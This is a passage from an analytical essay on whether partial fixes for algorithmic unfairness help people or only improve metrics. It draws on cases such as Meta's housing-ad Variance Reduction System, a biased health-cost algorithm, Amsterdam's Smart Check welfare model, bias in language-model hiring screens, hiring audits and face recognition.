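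Teams can also choose fixes that depend less on forecasts. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) addresses the risk that discrimination increases when people follow a fair algorithm's advice only some of the time. Suppose loan officers approve 80 of 100 qualified applicants in one group and 70 of 100 in another, and an algorithm recommends approving 85 in each. If the officers accept its extra recommendations only for the first group, the gap grows from 10 people to 15.

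The paper proposes looking for recommendations that cannot make decisions less fair, whichever ones people follow. In this example, the algorithm could endorse the officers' existing approvals and recommend ten more people, all from the second group. The gap would then be between zero and ten, however many of those recommendations the officers accepted. This protects only against uncertainty about which recommendations people will follow. It does not address whether the system will spread or outlast its usefulness.

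### Whether ambivalent teams can be trusted to judge

A team that cares little about fairness is badly placed to answer these questions. It may not even measure fairness, and then it cannot tell who gains from a fix. Judging case by case also makes excuses easier. A team that wants to launch can predict that its fix will have no bad effects, and a team that wants to avoid the work can say that a fix might legitimise the system.

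Better intentions would not remove all disagreement. Green acknowledges that the questions have no neutral answers and that many companies benefit from a formal idea of fairness, which costs them little. Supporters of formal fairness tend to deny that social hierarchy is involved even in pretrial detention. Green proposes giving disadvantaged communities a significant say in the answers. A public court could do this, but it would be harder for a private lender, whose applicants may not know the model exists.

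A more practical answer is to divide the work. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that measuring a disparity does not show who is responsible for correcting it. An engineer cannot fund schools or abolish bail, but can measure who benefits from a fix and record the disparity that remains. Executives know whether they plan to sell the product more widely. Regulators and the people affected are better placed to judge whether the system should exist.

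Conventional fairness metrics are still useful in this arrangement. As Sahlgren argues in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* (2024), they complement broader approaches because the two address different questions. An ambivalent team can measure a fairness gap competently but may not be the right group to decide what it means. The team can go ahead with a small fix that has clear beneficiaries and publish the results, but someone outside the team should review a fix that would bring the system to many more people.

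## Whether fixes help people or only improve the measurement

People who hold the three positions all reject levelling down. Their first disagreement is factual, about how often a smaller gap on a fairness metric means that somebody is better off. Partial fixes deserve the benefit of the doubt if it nearly always does, but each fix needs its own evidence if teams often improve only the metric.

In the loan example, the team could close the gap without helping the first group by making the original model stricter with the second. If the model wrongly rejected 150 qualified people in the second group instead of 100, it would reject 30% of qualified applicants in both groups. The gap would be zero, but the lender would turn away 50 more qualified people and approve nobody new. The ordinary partial fix helps 30 people but leaves a gap of four points, so a manager who compares the two changes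 by the gap alone will choose the one that hurts 50 people.

Few teams would do this on purpose. It happens more easily when software makes the adjustments, because a program designed only to shrink a gap can do so by raising one group's results or by lowering the other's. The best-documented example of this risk is Meta's system for making its housing ads fairer.

### How Meta's system works

A landlord who advertises a flat on Facebook chooses an audience, and Meta's software decides which members of that audience see the ad. The software favours people it predicts will click, so it can leave out a group the advertiser never meant to exclude. Albert's *Don't count on Meta's new AI system to solve discriminatory ads* describes a German experiment in which Facebook showed an ad for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women.

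The US government accused Meta of discriminating in this way with housing ads. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but promised to bring the people who see each housing ad closer to the audience the advertiser chose. To do this, it introduced the Variance Reduction System for housing ads in January 2023. That October, Meta announced that it had extended the system to job and credit ads, though the settlement did not require this (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*).

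The system starts from the "eligible audience", meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Once enough people have seen the housing ad, the system compares the breakdown of its views by sex and race with that of the eligible audience. Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. It adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can use them to identify individuals.

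The difference between the two audiences is called the variance:

Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − share of views received|

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men account for 40% of the ad's views and women for 60%, the variance is half the sum of the two 10-point gaps, or 10%. A tenth of the views would have to move from women to men for the ad's audience to match the eligible one.

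The system moves those views by changing bids. Each time a user could see an ad, Meta holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the user acts on the ad + quality score

Suppose the landlord bids $2 to show a particular man an ad, the software estimates a 3% chance of a click, and the ad's quality score is 0.01. The ad's total value is 0.07, so it loses to a rival ad with a total value of 0.08. If too few men have seen the landlord's ad, the system can multiply the bid by 1.25, which raises the total to 0.085, and the ad wins the auction. The system can also lower bids for a group that has seen the ad too often. It keeps measuring the variance and adjusting bids while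 the ad runs.

### What the settlement measured

The settlement's targets concern the share of housing ads whose variance stays below 5% or 10%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) compares these targets with Meta's results from May to August 2024. For ads with more than 1,000 views, the figures were:

| Variance | Share of ads required | Share of ads achieved |
|---|---|---|
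| By sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| By sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| By estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| By estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta therefore did more than the settlement required. Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta pays and the Justice Department approved. It recalculated the figures from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its results matched Meta's exactly. This shows that Meta calculated the figures correctly, but not that the totals were right.

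Albert quotes Daniel Kahn Gillmor of the American Civil Liberties Union, who complained in 2023 that the reviewers "should at least document how big their blind spot is". The 2024 report partly addresses his complaint. Guidehouse examined the views that Meta had left out, for instance because it didn't know a user's sex, and found that there were too few of them to affect the result.

Even if the totals were perfectly accurate, there would be a larger problem, because the settlement counts views rather than people. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, and each group accounts for 50 views of an ad for a flat. The variance is zero, even if the men's views come from 50 men who each saw the ad once and the women's come from ten women who each saw it five times. In that case, five times as many men as women have learned about the flat. *Addressing Discrimination in Social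 Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers and enforcement agencies, therefore recommends measuring an ad's reach, the number of different users who see it.

The baseline is also questionable. Meta weights each person in the eligible audience by how many ads of any kind they saw in the past month. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women but the men saw 60% of those ads, the system aims to give men 60% of the views. This is partly reasonable, because people who spend more time on Facebook have more chances to see any ad. But a group that uses Facebook less will have a lower target, even if its members need housing just as much.

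The targets also count every ad with enough views equally, whether it has a thousand views or a million. Meta can miss the 10% target for race on 19% of its housing ads. To see how much this might matter, Imana and colleagues looked at nearly 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes figures, and found that the 19% with the most views received 79% of all views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet its target while leaving most views uncorrected. Nobody has shown that Meta does this, and the reviewer could check by comparing how many views the passing and failing ads received.

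Finally, the settlement does not prevent total views from falling. Meta could satisfy it by showing an ad less often to the group that sees it most.

### What happened to the people who saw the ads

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system, using only what any advertiser can buy. They ran each ad twice, once with the system on and once with it off. Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads, and the label switches the system on, so they could not run a real housing ad with the system off. Instead, they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and labelled one copy of each as a housing ad.

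Each copy ran for a day on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of black and white men and women. The researchers tested each of the six ads on three audiences for race and three for sex, which made 36 pairs.

The system worked as intended under the settlement. Turning it on reduced the variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The variance by sex needed less correction because it was already under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

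These results are good evidence that the system makes audiences more alike, but weaker evidence that it brings them to the right mix. Outsiders cannot see Meta's baseline, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were likely to fall close to their own average whether or not that average matched Meta's baseline.

The system's drawbacks do not depend on that estimate. With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. This is probably because the system pays extra for views from one group and passes up cheaper views from another, so the same budget buys fewer views.

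The hair-product ad's ordinary audience leaned towards black women, so a fair correction would have shown it to more men and more white people. Instead, four of the six comparisons showed levelling down, with both groups seeing the ad less. This happened in all three comparisons by sex and one of the three by race. In another comparison by race, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain as many.

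The results also involve a single ad, which initially favoured black women. If an ad for a flat is skewed towards white men, the system might show it to more black women even while its total audience shrinks, and some people would consider that a fair trade-off. The campaigns were small, and the two copies of each ad faced different competition because they ran on separate audiences. Larger campaigns could turn out better or worse.

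Meta's voluntary extension of the system to credit and employment ads seems to have achieved much less. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, black users made up 43% to 44% of its audience. With a credit or employment label, they made up 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% for the unlabelled ad. The settlement's targets cover only housing, and Meta has more freedom in how strictly it applies the system elsewhere.

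None of these figures measure whether anyone found a home. Someone looking for a flat gains from the system only if it shows them an ad they would otherwise have missed. Some people probably do gain, but the fall in reach implies that even more people miss ads they would otherwise have seen.

### A better design for the same goal

A 10% loss of reach might be acceptable if there were no better way to provide equal access, but Imana and colleagues found one. They ran separate $5 campaigns for black women, black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the separate campaigns reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person.

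Advertisers could not easily adopt this method themselves. Meta doesn't let them target housing ads in the US by gender, and few of them know their audience's race. But Meta already estimates race for its own system and offers tools that divide a campaign's budget automatically, so it could split budgets for them.

The method has drawbacks. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal numbers of views, and the number of campaigns grows quickly as a company adds traits. With two sexes, four racial categories and five age bands, each ad would need 40 budgets. Imana and colleagues offer the method as proof that something better is possible, not as a finished replacement.

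Splitting a budget by race may also look legally riskier than Meta's approach, which adjusts bids without giving the software any individual's race or sex. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if Meta's system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using those traits directly.

The comparison suggests that reducing unfairness is not always progress. Meta met its targets, so it had no legal reason to look for a design that would have served every group better. If the settlement had required Meta to count people and keep total reach from falling, the same engineers would have had to build a different system.

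### Changing what an algorithm predicts

The algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care also came close to satisfying sufficiency, a common fairness measure. In the 2019 study *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared its scores with the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and a given score meant nearly the same cost in both groups. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

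Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cutoff, black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the damage by repeatedly replacing the healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, the increase on which Mullainathan based his estimate. But the calculation uses patients' actual health during the year, which is unknown when an algorithm selects them.

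A second experiment gives a better idea of what a real replacement could do. The researchers trained new models on the hospital's records, changing only the target. When the model predicted total costs, 14.1% of the patients in its top 3% were black. When it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up, 26.7% were. The improvement is smaller than the first calculation suggests, but the black share still nearly doubles without the model using race.

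Predicting illness instead of cost made the model modestly worse at identifying patients with high spending. The cost model's highest-ranked patients accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the illness model's. A health system that mainly wants to save money might care about this difference, but one that wants to find sick people has less reason to.

Leaving the final decision to doctors did not solve the problem. Of the patients doctors enrolled, 19.2% were black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

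Some patients lose from this fix because the programme has a limited number of places, and each new patient takes one from somebody else. When a health system changes its target, a sicker patient gets the place that a healthier one gives up. This differs from levelling down, where the lender rejects 50 more people in the second group and nobody gets their loans. A rule against ever making anyone worse off would block this fix, so a team needs to consider how much people needed what they lost as well as how many people lost.

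### Whether the selected patients became healthier

The manufacturer's prototype of a repaired algorithm helps nobody until health systems use it, and a place in a care programme helps patients only if the programme works. Obermeyer and colleagues describe such programmes as widely considered effective, but *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) notes that some randomised trials found large reductions in hospital visits while others found little or no effect.

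The results may be mixed because programmes choose the wrong patients. Someone in a coma has a high risk of further hospital care but cannot use help with appointments and medicines, whereas someone who has just started taking insulin might benefit a lot. Sheth and colleagues tested this idea in Washington State with 9,266 adults on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. At first, all the clinics ranked patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. In September 2024, one group of clinics began ranking them by how much the programme would probably reduce that risk. Staff received a list of patients each month without knowing which method had produced it.

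After the switch, emergency visits and hospital stays fell by 92 per 1,000 patient-months compared with the trend at the other clinics. The effect was similar across racial groups. The earlier study of the cost algorithm lacks this kind of evidence about what happened to patients after a change of target, and covers only who was on the list.

This evidence still supports fixing the cost algorithm only indirectly. The clinics were not trying to correct a racial bias, and they changed to a different target from the one Obermeyer and colleagues tested. Managers chose which clinics would switch, so the two groups of clinics may have differed in other ways. The research team also includes staff of Waymark, the company that provides the programme and earns money when hospital visits fall. Both methods ranked only the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, so anyone wrongly scored below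 that cutoff would not have gained.

The study also illustrates the reverse of levelling down, in which every group benefits equally. The gaps between groups stay the same, so a team that reports only gaps will record no progress.

### A fix that failed in a live trial

Amsterdam made an unusually careful attempt to build a fair model and then abandoned it. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation into Smart Check, which the city designed to flag welfare applications that needed closer scrutiny. The city consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients, whose members objected to the project.

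The developers did not give the model applicants' nationality or gender, but when they tested it on past cases, it still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. They then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence on the model. In further tests, the disparity largely disappeared.

The city then tried the model on new applications in 2023, and the model showed a bias in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also failed to deliver the fewer and better investigations the city had hoped for, and the city ended the project.

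A team can reweight its data until the error rates match for one set of past applicants, but future applicants may be different. Error rates for small groups also vary a good deal by chance. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 of 100 people in each of two groups. If it wrongly flags 14 and 7 in the next batch, the first group's rate will be twice the second's, even if the model hasn't changed. A single test that finds no gap is therefore weak evidence that a fix will last.

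Amsterdam's fix helped no applicants, but its trial of the model may have protected some. Before relying on the model, the city compared it with caseworkers on real applications. If officials had stopped after testing it on past cases, they could have truthfully announced that they had removed the bias and then put the model into general use.

### A fix for language models that worked only in simple tests

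Companies that use language models to screen job applicants can apply an even easier fix by instructing the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested this on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and on several models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They showed the models job candidates of different races and sexes and compared how often the models recommended interviewing each group.

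In simple tests, such instructions had appeared to remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and a direction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% despite the instructions. The models favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men, so a company that tested only for bias against black people and women would have missed the problem.

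The researchers got better results by identifying the patterns in a model's internal calculations that represent race and sex, then neutralising them while the model was running. This usually brought the difference below 1%, and it never exceeded 2.5%. An employer can do this only with access to the model's internals, which companies that sell language models as an online service do not normally give their customers. Employers without that access have to rely on instructions or ask the supplier to make the fix.

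These were experiments rather than real hiring decisions, and newer models may behave differently. But they show how an employer could make a fix in good faith, confirm that it works, and still treat applicants unequally once the product is in use.

### Which features separate the better fixes

Fixes seem to do more good when they address the cause of a disparity. Changing the health algorithm's target did this, whereas Meta kept its click predictions and adjusted bids to correct the results. Muhammad Ali, a researcher whom Albert interviewed, admired the engineering but called the result a "weird, complex system" for one small problem that Meta's own design had created.

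This is a useful guide but not a reliable rule. Amsterdam's developers changed their model's training data, which is closer to the cause than adjusting its outputs, and the fix still failed. Lowering a lender's threshold adjusts only the output, but that doesn't make the loans less useful to the 30 people who get them.

What the team counts matters more. If the lender counts the qualified people it rejects in each group, it will notice at once that levelling down rejects 50 more of them. If Meta had to report how many different people saw each housing ad, and how many would have seen it without the system, a regulator could spot a fall in reach that the variance figures don't show. These counts are not hard to produce. Meta already tells advertisers how many people their ads reach, and outside researchers used those figures to test its system.

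The count also has to come from conditions close to real use. Amsterdam learned from a trial on new applications that its repair had failed, and researchers discovered the weakness of anti-bias instructions only after they added ordinary details about an employer. A team that tests a fix on the same cases it used to design the fix will usually overestimate how well it works.

These few cases cannot show what share of all partial fixes help people. Researchers tend to study prominent and disputed systems, and they rarely evaluate a lender that quietly lowers a threshold.

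## Whether fairness measures protect unfair systems from challenge

A fix that helps people can still do harm overall if it keeps an unfair system in use for longer. Critics think a fix could do this by narrowing the debate to accuracy, making the system usable on more people, satisfying people who would have pressed for more, or giving the system's owner a defence. Researchers have rarely tested these mechanisms on machine-learning products. The best evidence comes from studies of employers' diversity policies, which, like fairness audits, give outsiders a visible reason to trust an organisation.

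### Diversity policies and discrimination complaints

*Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) reports six experiments on whether diversity policies make people take discrimination less seriously. All the participants were white, and three of the experiments used only men.

In one, 66 men read about a firm's training programme for managers. Some read that it was called "Fostering Women's Success" and others that it was called "Fostering Employee Success". They all then saw a list of 20 men and 20 women with matching qualifications who had applied for a job, followed by a shortlist of seven men and three women. Men who had read about the women's programme were less inclined to side with women who sued the firm. Four other experiments had similar results:

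| Participants | Sign of fairness | What they rated | With the sign | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 men | Training for women's success | Likelihood of siding with women who sued (1–7) | 2.57 | 3.23 |
| 39 male students | Diversity statement and training | Whether the firm discriminated by sex (1–10) | 6.85 | 8.53 |
| 61 men | Award for treatment of working mothers | Validity of women's lawsuit (1–7) | 4.22 | 4.87 |
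| 150 adults | Diversity statement | Validity of a black employee's claim (1–7) | 4.35 | 4.79 |
| 53 people with management experience | Listing their own employer's diversity efforts | Validity of a black employee's claim (1–7) | 3.50 | 4.86 |

The facts of each case were the same with and without the sign, so the sign reduced opposition without reducing the harm, which is what critics mean by legitimation.

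The students saw pay data in which women earned 81% as much as equally qualified men. Those who had read the diversity statement remembered the gap as well as the others did, but they were less likely to call it discrimination.

Promotion rates can still affect people's judgments of a firm's fairness more than a diversity statement does. In the remaining experiment, 245 people read either a diversity statement or a general mission statement, and some also saw the firm's promotion rates. The diversity statement raised their rating of the firm's fairness to minorities by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. People who learned that the firm promoted 28% of white employees and 10% of minority employees rated it 1.4 points lower than people who learned that it promoted 25% of each. Among people who saw the unequal rates, the statement's effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

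The effect also occurs among people who face discrimination. In one of three experiments reported in *It's Fair for Us*, women saw a company as fairer and less discriminatory when it had won recognition for its gender diversity practices.

These experiments are the best evidence that a sign of fairness can satisfy potential critics. They are also relevant to the owner's defence, because some participants answered as if they were jurors. But most of the samples were small, and no participant decided a real case. A diversity statement also changes nothing by itself, whereas the lender's fix gives loans to 30 more people. The lender would therefore deserve somewhat less opposition, and the experiments cannot show whether people would reduce their opposition by more than a real but partial improvement deserves.

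### Disparities produced by an algorithm

People may object less to a disparity because an algorithm produced it. In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (2021), Bonezzi and Ostinelli compared reactions to unequal outcomes from algorithms and from humans. People were less likely to see bias in the algorithms' decisions, because they believed algorithms treat everyone alike. Members of stigmatised groups shared this perception. People were also less willing to act against the possible discrimination when it came from an algorithm.

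*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) found that people are also less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. But companies also get less praise when an algorithm, rather than their employees, reduces gender inequality. A company that advertises a fairer algorithm to improve its reputation may therefore be disappointed.

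However, in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) found that people rated risk assessments as less fair when they came from an algorithm rather than a human, even though both were equally accurate and equally biased. This may be compatible with the earlier findings, since someone can dislike being judged by a machine without suspecting it of prejudice.

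This research compares algorithms with people, not repaired algorithms with unrepaired ones, so none of it directly tests partial fixes. Bonezzi and Ostinelli's result supports the worry that replacing human decision-makers with software protects a disparity from challenge. It also weakens the case for leaving the software unrepaired, which depends on people complaining until the owner abandons the system. People may not complain much about an algorithm even if nobody has fixed it.

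### Labels, audits and claims of being unbiased

Experiments on how companies describe their AI are more directly relevant, and their results are mixed. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, found that labels raised people's trust in AI and willingness to use it by more when the stakes were high. But *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect on trust.

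Job applicants seem hard to persuade that hiring software is unbiased. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment with nearly 250 people, from which Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler concluded that employers should not try, because applicants won't believe them and may resent the attempt. The Page Center's *Communicating with job candidates about the ethical use of AI* describes another experiment, in which a company gained more trust from a policy of telling candidates about its AI than from a third-party audit.

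Yakov Bart, a marketing professor at Northeastern University, and colleagues found that people think better of a hiring algorithm when they learn that it is "blind" to gender, race or age. But deleting these features is usually the least effective fix, so a company could win approval with a change that helps almost nobody.

These experiments offer some evidence on whether a fix satisfies potential critics, but they mostly measure trust, which doesn't rule out opposition. An applicant may trust a company a little more and still sue after an unfair rejection. People who lead campaigns against a system are also likely to know more about it than the average participant and to be harder to reassure.

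### How courts treat signs of compliance

American judges have often accepted employers' anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures as signs of fairness without checking what they achieve. Many employers adopted them because civil rights law was vague about what it required. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) traces how employers, and then judges, came to treat these measures as compliance. Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible forms of a rule with little change in outcomes. It often involves decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily work.

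Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, studied whether this helps employers win. They analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded each time a judge showed what the researchers call deference, which means treating a policy or procedure as evidence against discrimination without seriously asking whether it worked.

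In one case, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. In its harassment policy, her employer told employees to complain to their immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused, and did not promise to protect people who complained. The judge acknowledged these problems but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

Deference appeared in 20% to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

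Each policy or procedure that a judge accepted without checking whether it was adequate was also associated with about two-thirds lower odds that the employee would win anything. For an employee with the sample's average 43% chance of at least a partial win, this would mean a drop to about 20%. Employees did nearly as badly when judges deferred this way as when judges checked a policy and found it adequate.

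Judges may have made up their minds first and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this fully explains the association. It held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held where the law forbade judges to draw inferences in the employer's favour. But the researchers accept that they cannot prove causation. They also had no independent measure of whether discrimination had occurred, and employers with better policies may have faced weaker claims.

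This is the strongest evidence from outside a laboratory that signs of fairness protect organisations. It is almost entirely about the owner's defence, and it concerns twentieth-century workplace policies, not repaired algorithms, but the parallel is plausible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of leading AI companies, points out that a good audit could help clear a company in a lawsuit and suggest that the blame lies elsewhere, for instance with a user.

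Some of the measures in these studies had an effect. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, who followed more than 700 organisations over 30 years. Diversity training did little for women and minorities, but agreements that held employers to specific targets increased their numbers in management. A judge can't tell these measures apart without asking for results as well as whether a programme exists.

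### Toolkits that help a team justify its model

Free software such as Fairlearn and AIF360 calculates fairness metrics and offers methods for reducing disparities. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, studied how these toolkits affect their users. They interviewed 30 practitioners about how they would build a model. Twenty already knew one of the two toolkits. The other ten planned a model without a toolkit, took a tutorial, and then tried a second task.

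The toolkits made practitioners more aware of algorithmic fairness and more likely to use methods for improving it. They could also encourage people to treat fairness as a box to tick, without considering what the metrics leave out. In the same study, some practitioners picked metrics afterwards to argue that their model was fair.

The main fairness criteria conflict, so picking metrics in this way can justify almost any model. If a team reports only the metrics its model passes, a manager or regulator will learn little about whom the model harms. The finding supports the claim that fairness work can give owners a defence, though Balayn and colleagues did not test whether anyone outside the team would accept it.

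The study gives less support to the claim that fairness work narrows the debate. The toolkits had no observed effect on whether practitioners considered wider harms, such as the poor working conditions of people who label data or the possibility that a system should not exist. If metrics displaced these concerns, practitioners should have raised them less often after the tutorial. But only ten people made that comparison, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

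### A clean average that hid unfair models

The hiring software company pymetrics shows how a reassuring result can be accurate but misleading. Applicants play online games, and a model built for each job recommends some applicants to the employer. Pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model. Its researchers published an analysis of all its recommendations together and found no disparity that would prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. In a study pymetrics funded, outside researchers also found that the seven models they inspected were built to avoid such disparities.

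*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million applications from 2018 to 2022. It applies the "four-fifths rule", under which a gap is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The rate for black applicants is 90% of the rate for white applicants, which passes the rule.

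But the guidelines apply to each job separately. Among the 772 positions with enough data on black applicants, about 82 (10.6%) failed the test, even after a correction for the number of tests. Those positions received about a quarter of black applicants' applications.

Averages can hide this because disparities in different jobs cancel out. Suppose a company recommends 80 of 100 black applicants and 65 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 45 of 100 black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants for finance jobs. It recommends 125 of the 200 applicants from each group, so the overall gap is zero. But black applicants for finance jobs are only 75% as likely as white applicants to be recommended.

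The study shows that the company could honestly cite evidence of fairness that would not have helped a black applicant to one of the 82 positions. This makes the worry about an owner's defence more credible, but there is no evidence that the company's claims defeated a complaint. The study does not show that the company's efforts failed, because the models might have been worse without them, and it does not compare the models with human recruiters. Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues the data without keeping a right to veto their findings, so in this case its openness helped outsiders to challenge its software.

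Other companies have kept more control over their audits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) reports that HireVue, another hiring software company, set the scope of an audit it had commissioned and managed what the public heard about it. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City tried to make such audits public. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The law largely lets auditors decide how to gain access to a tool and what evidence to collect, and it sets no limit on the gap between groups.

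Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers and found 18 with posted audits. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

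That discretion makes the published audits a biased sample, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to its software. The rules also let auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which could hide disparities just as the overall pymetrics figures did.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits made under the law and found problems with the data, the metrics and the demographic groups covered. They work for an auditing firm that sells compliance software, so they stand to gain from more thorough requirements, but other researchers have raised similar concerns.

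The law is good evidence that a fairness rule can produce very little fairness work, but not that audits silence critics. So few audits exist that they are unlikely to have reassured the public, and researchers have used the shortage to criticise both the law and the employers.

### Face recognition after Gender Shades

Later events provide a test of Hassein's argument that better face recognition would lead to more surveillance. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified people as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

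Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. The error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen sharply:

| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The companies' overall error rates fell too, so this was not levelling down. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, still made errors on 31.4% of darker-skinned women. The comparison suggests that public criticism prompted the improvements, although the control group contains only Amazon and one other company left out of that audit, the smaller firm Kairos.

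Opposition to face recognition continued after IBM and Microsoft had narrowed the accuracy gaps in their products. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its software, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it. The audits had given campaigners memorable figures to use against the technology, which may have strengthened the opposition.

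Police continued to use facial recognition from other suppliers, and it was still biased. In December 2025 *The Guardian* reported on tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory of software that police use to search a national database of photographs. At one setting, searches produced false matches for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of black people. Police leaders had learned of the bias in 2024 and greatly reduced it by raising the similarity score needed for a match. They reversed the change a month later, after the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14% and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

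Hassein hoped that poor performance on black faces would limit police use. In this case it did not, because the police knowingly returned to a setting that produced more false matches. The errors did not protect black people from surveillance, and they exposed more of them to wrongful suspicion. The Home Office responded to the findings by saying it had bought a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests. Critics of partial fixes worry about this kind of statement because it addresses the software's errors but not objections to the searches themselves.

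It is doubtful that the fixes after *Gender Shades* caused police to use face recognition more widely. The audit tested whether software could tell men from women, which is a different task from matching a face to a name. Face recognition was also becoming more accurate overall, so police might have bought more of it even if nobody had raised concerns about fairness. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar police forces' purchases from a supplier that reduced its racial gap and from one that did not. The record shows only that some improvements came before some of the growth in police use.

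### Critics of pretrial risk scores

Risk scores for defendants are a partial reform that did not satisfy critics. Reformers promoted them as a fairer basis for detention than cash bail, but opposition grew after ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, and in 2018 more than 100 civil rights and community groups signed a statement of concern about the scores.

In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted the scores, withdrew its support. It objected that, however good the science behind them, the scores rely on data that reflect structural racism. Years of argument about error rates had evidently not stopped its staff from asking whether courts should use the scores at all. This is evidence against two of the mechanisms, that fairness measures narrow the debate and that they satisfy people who would otherwise have pressed for more.

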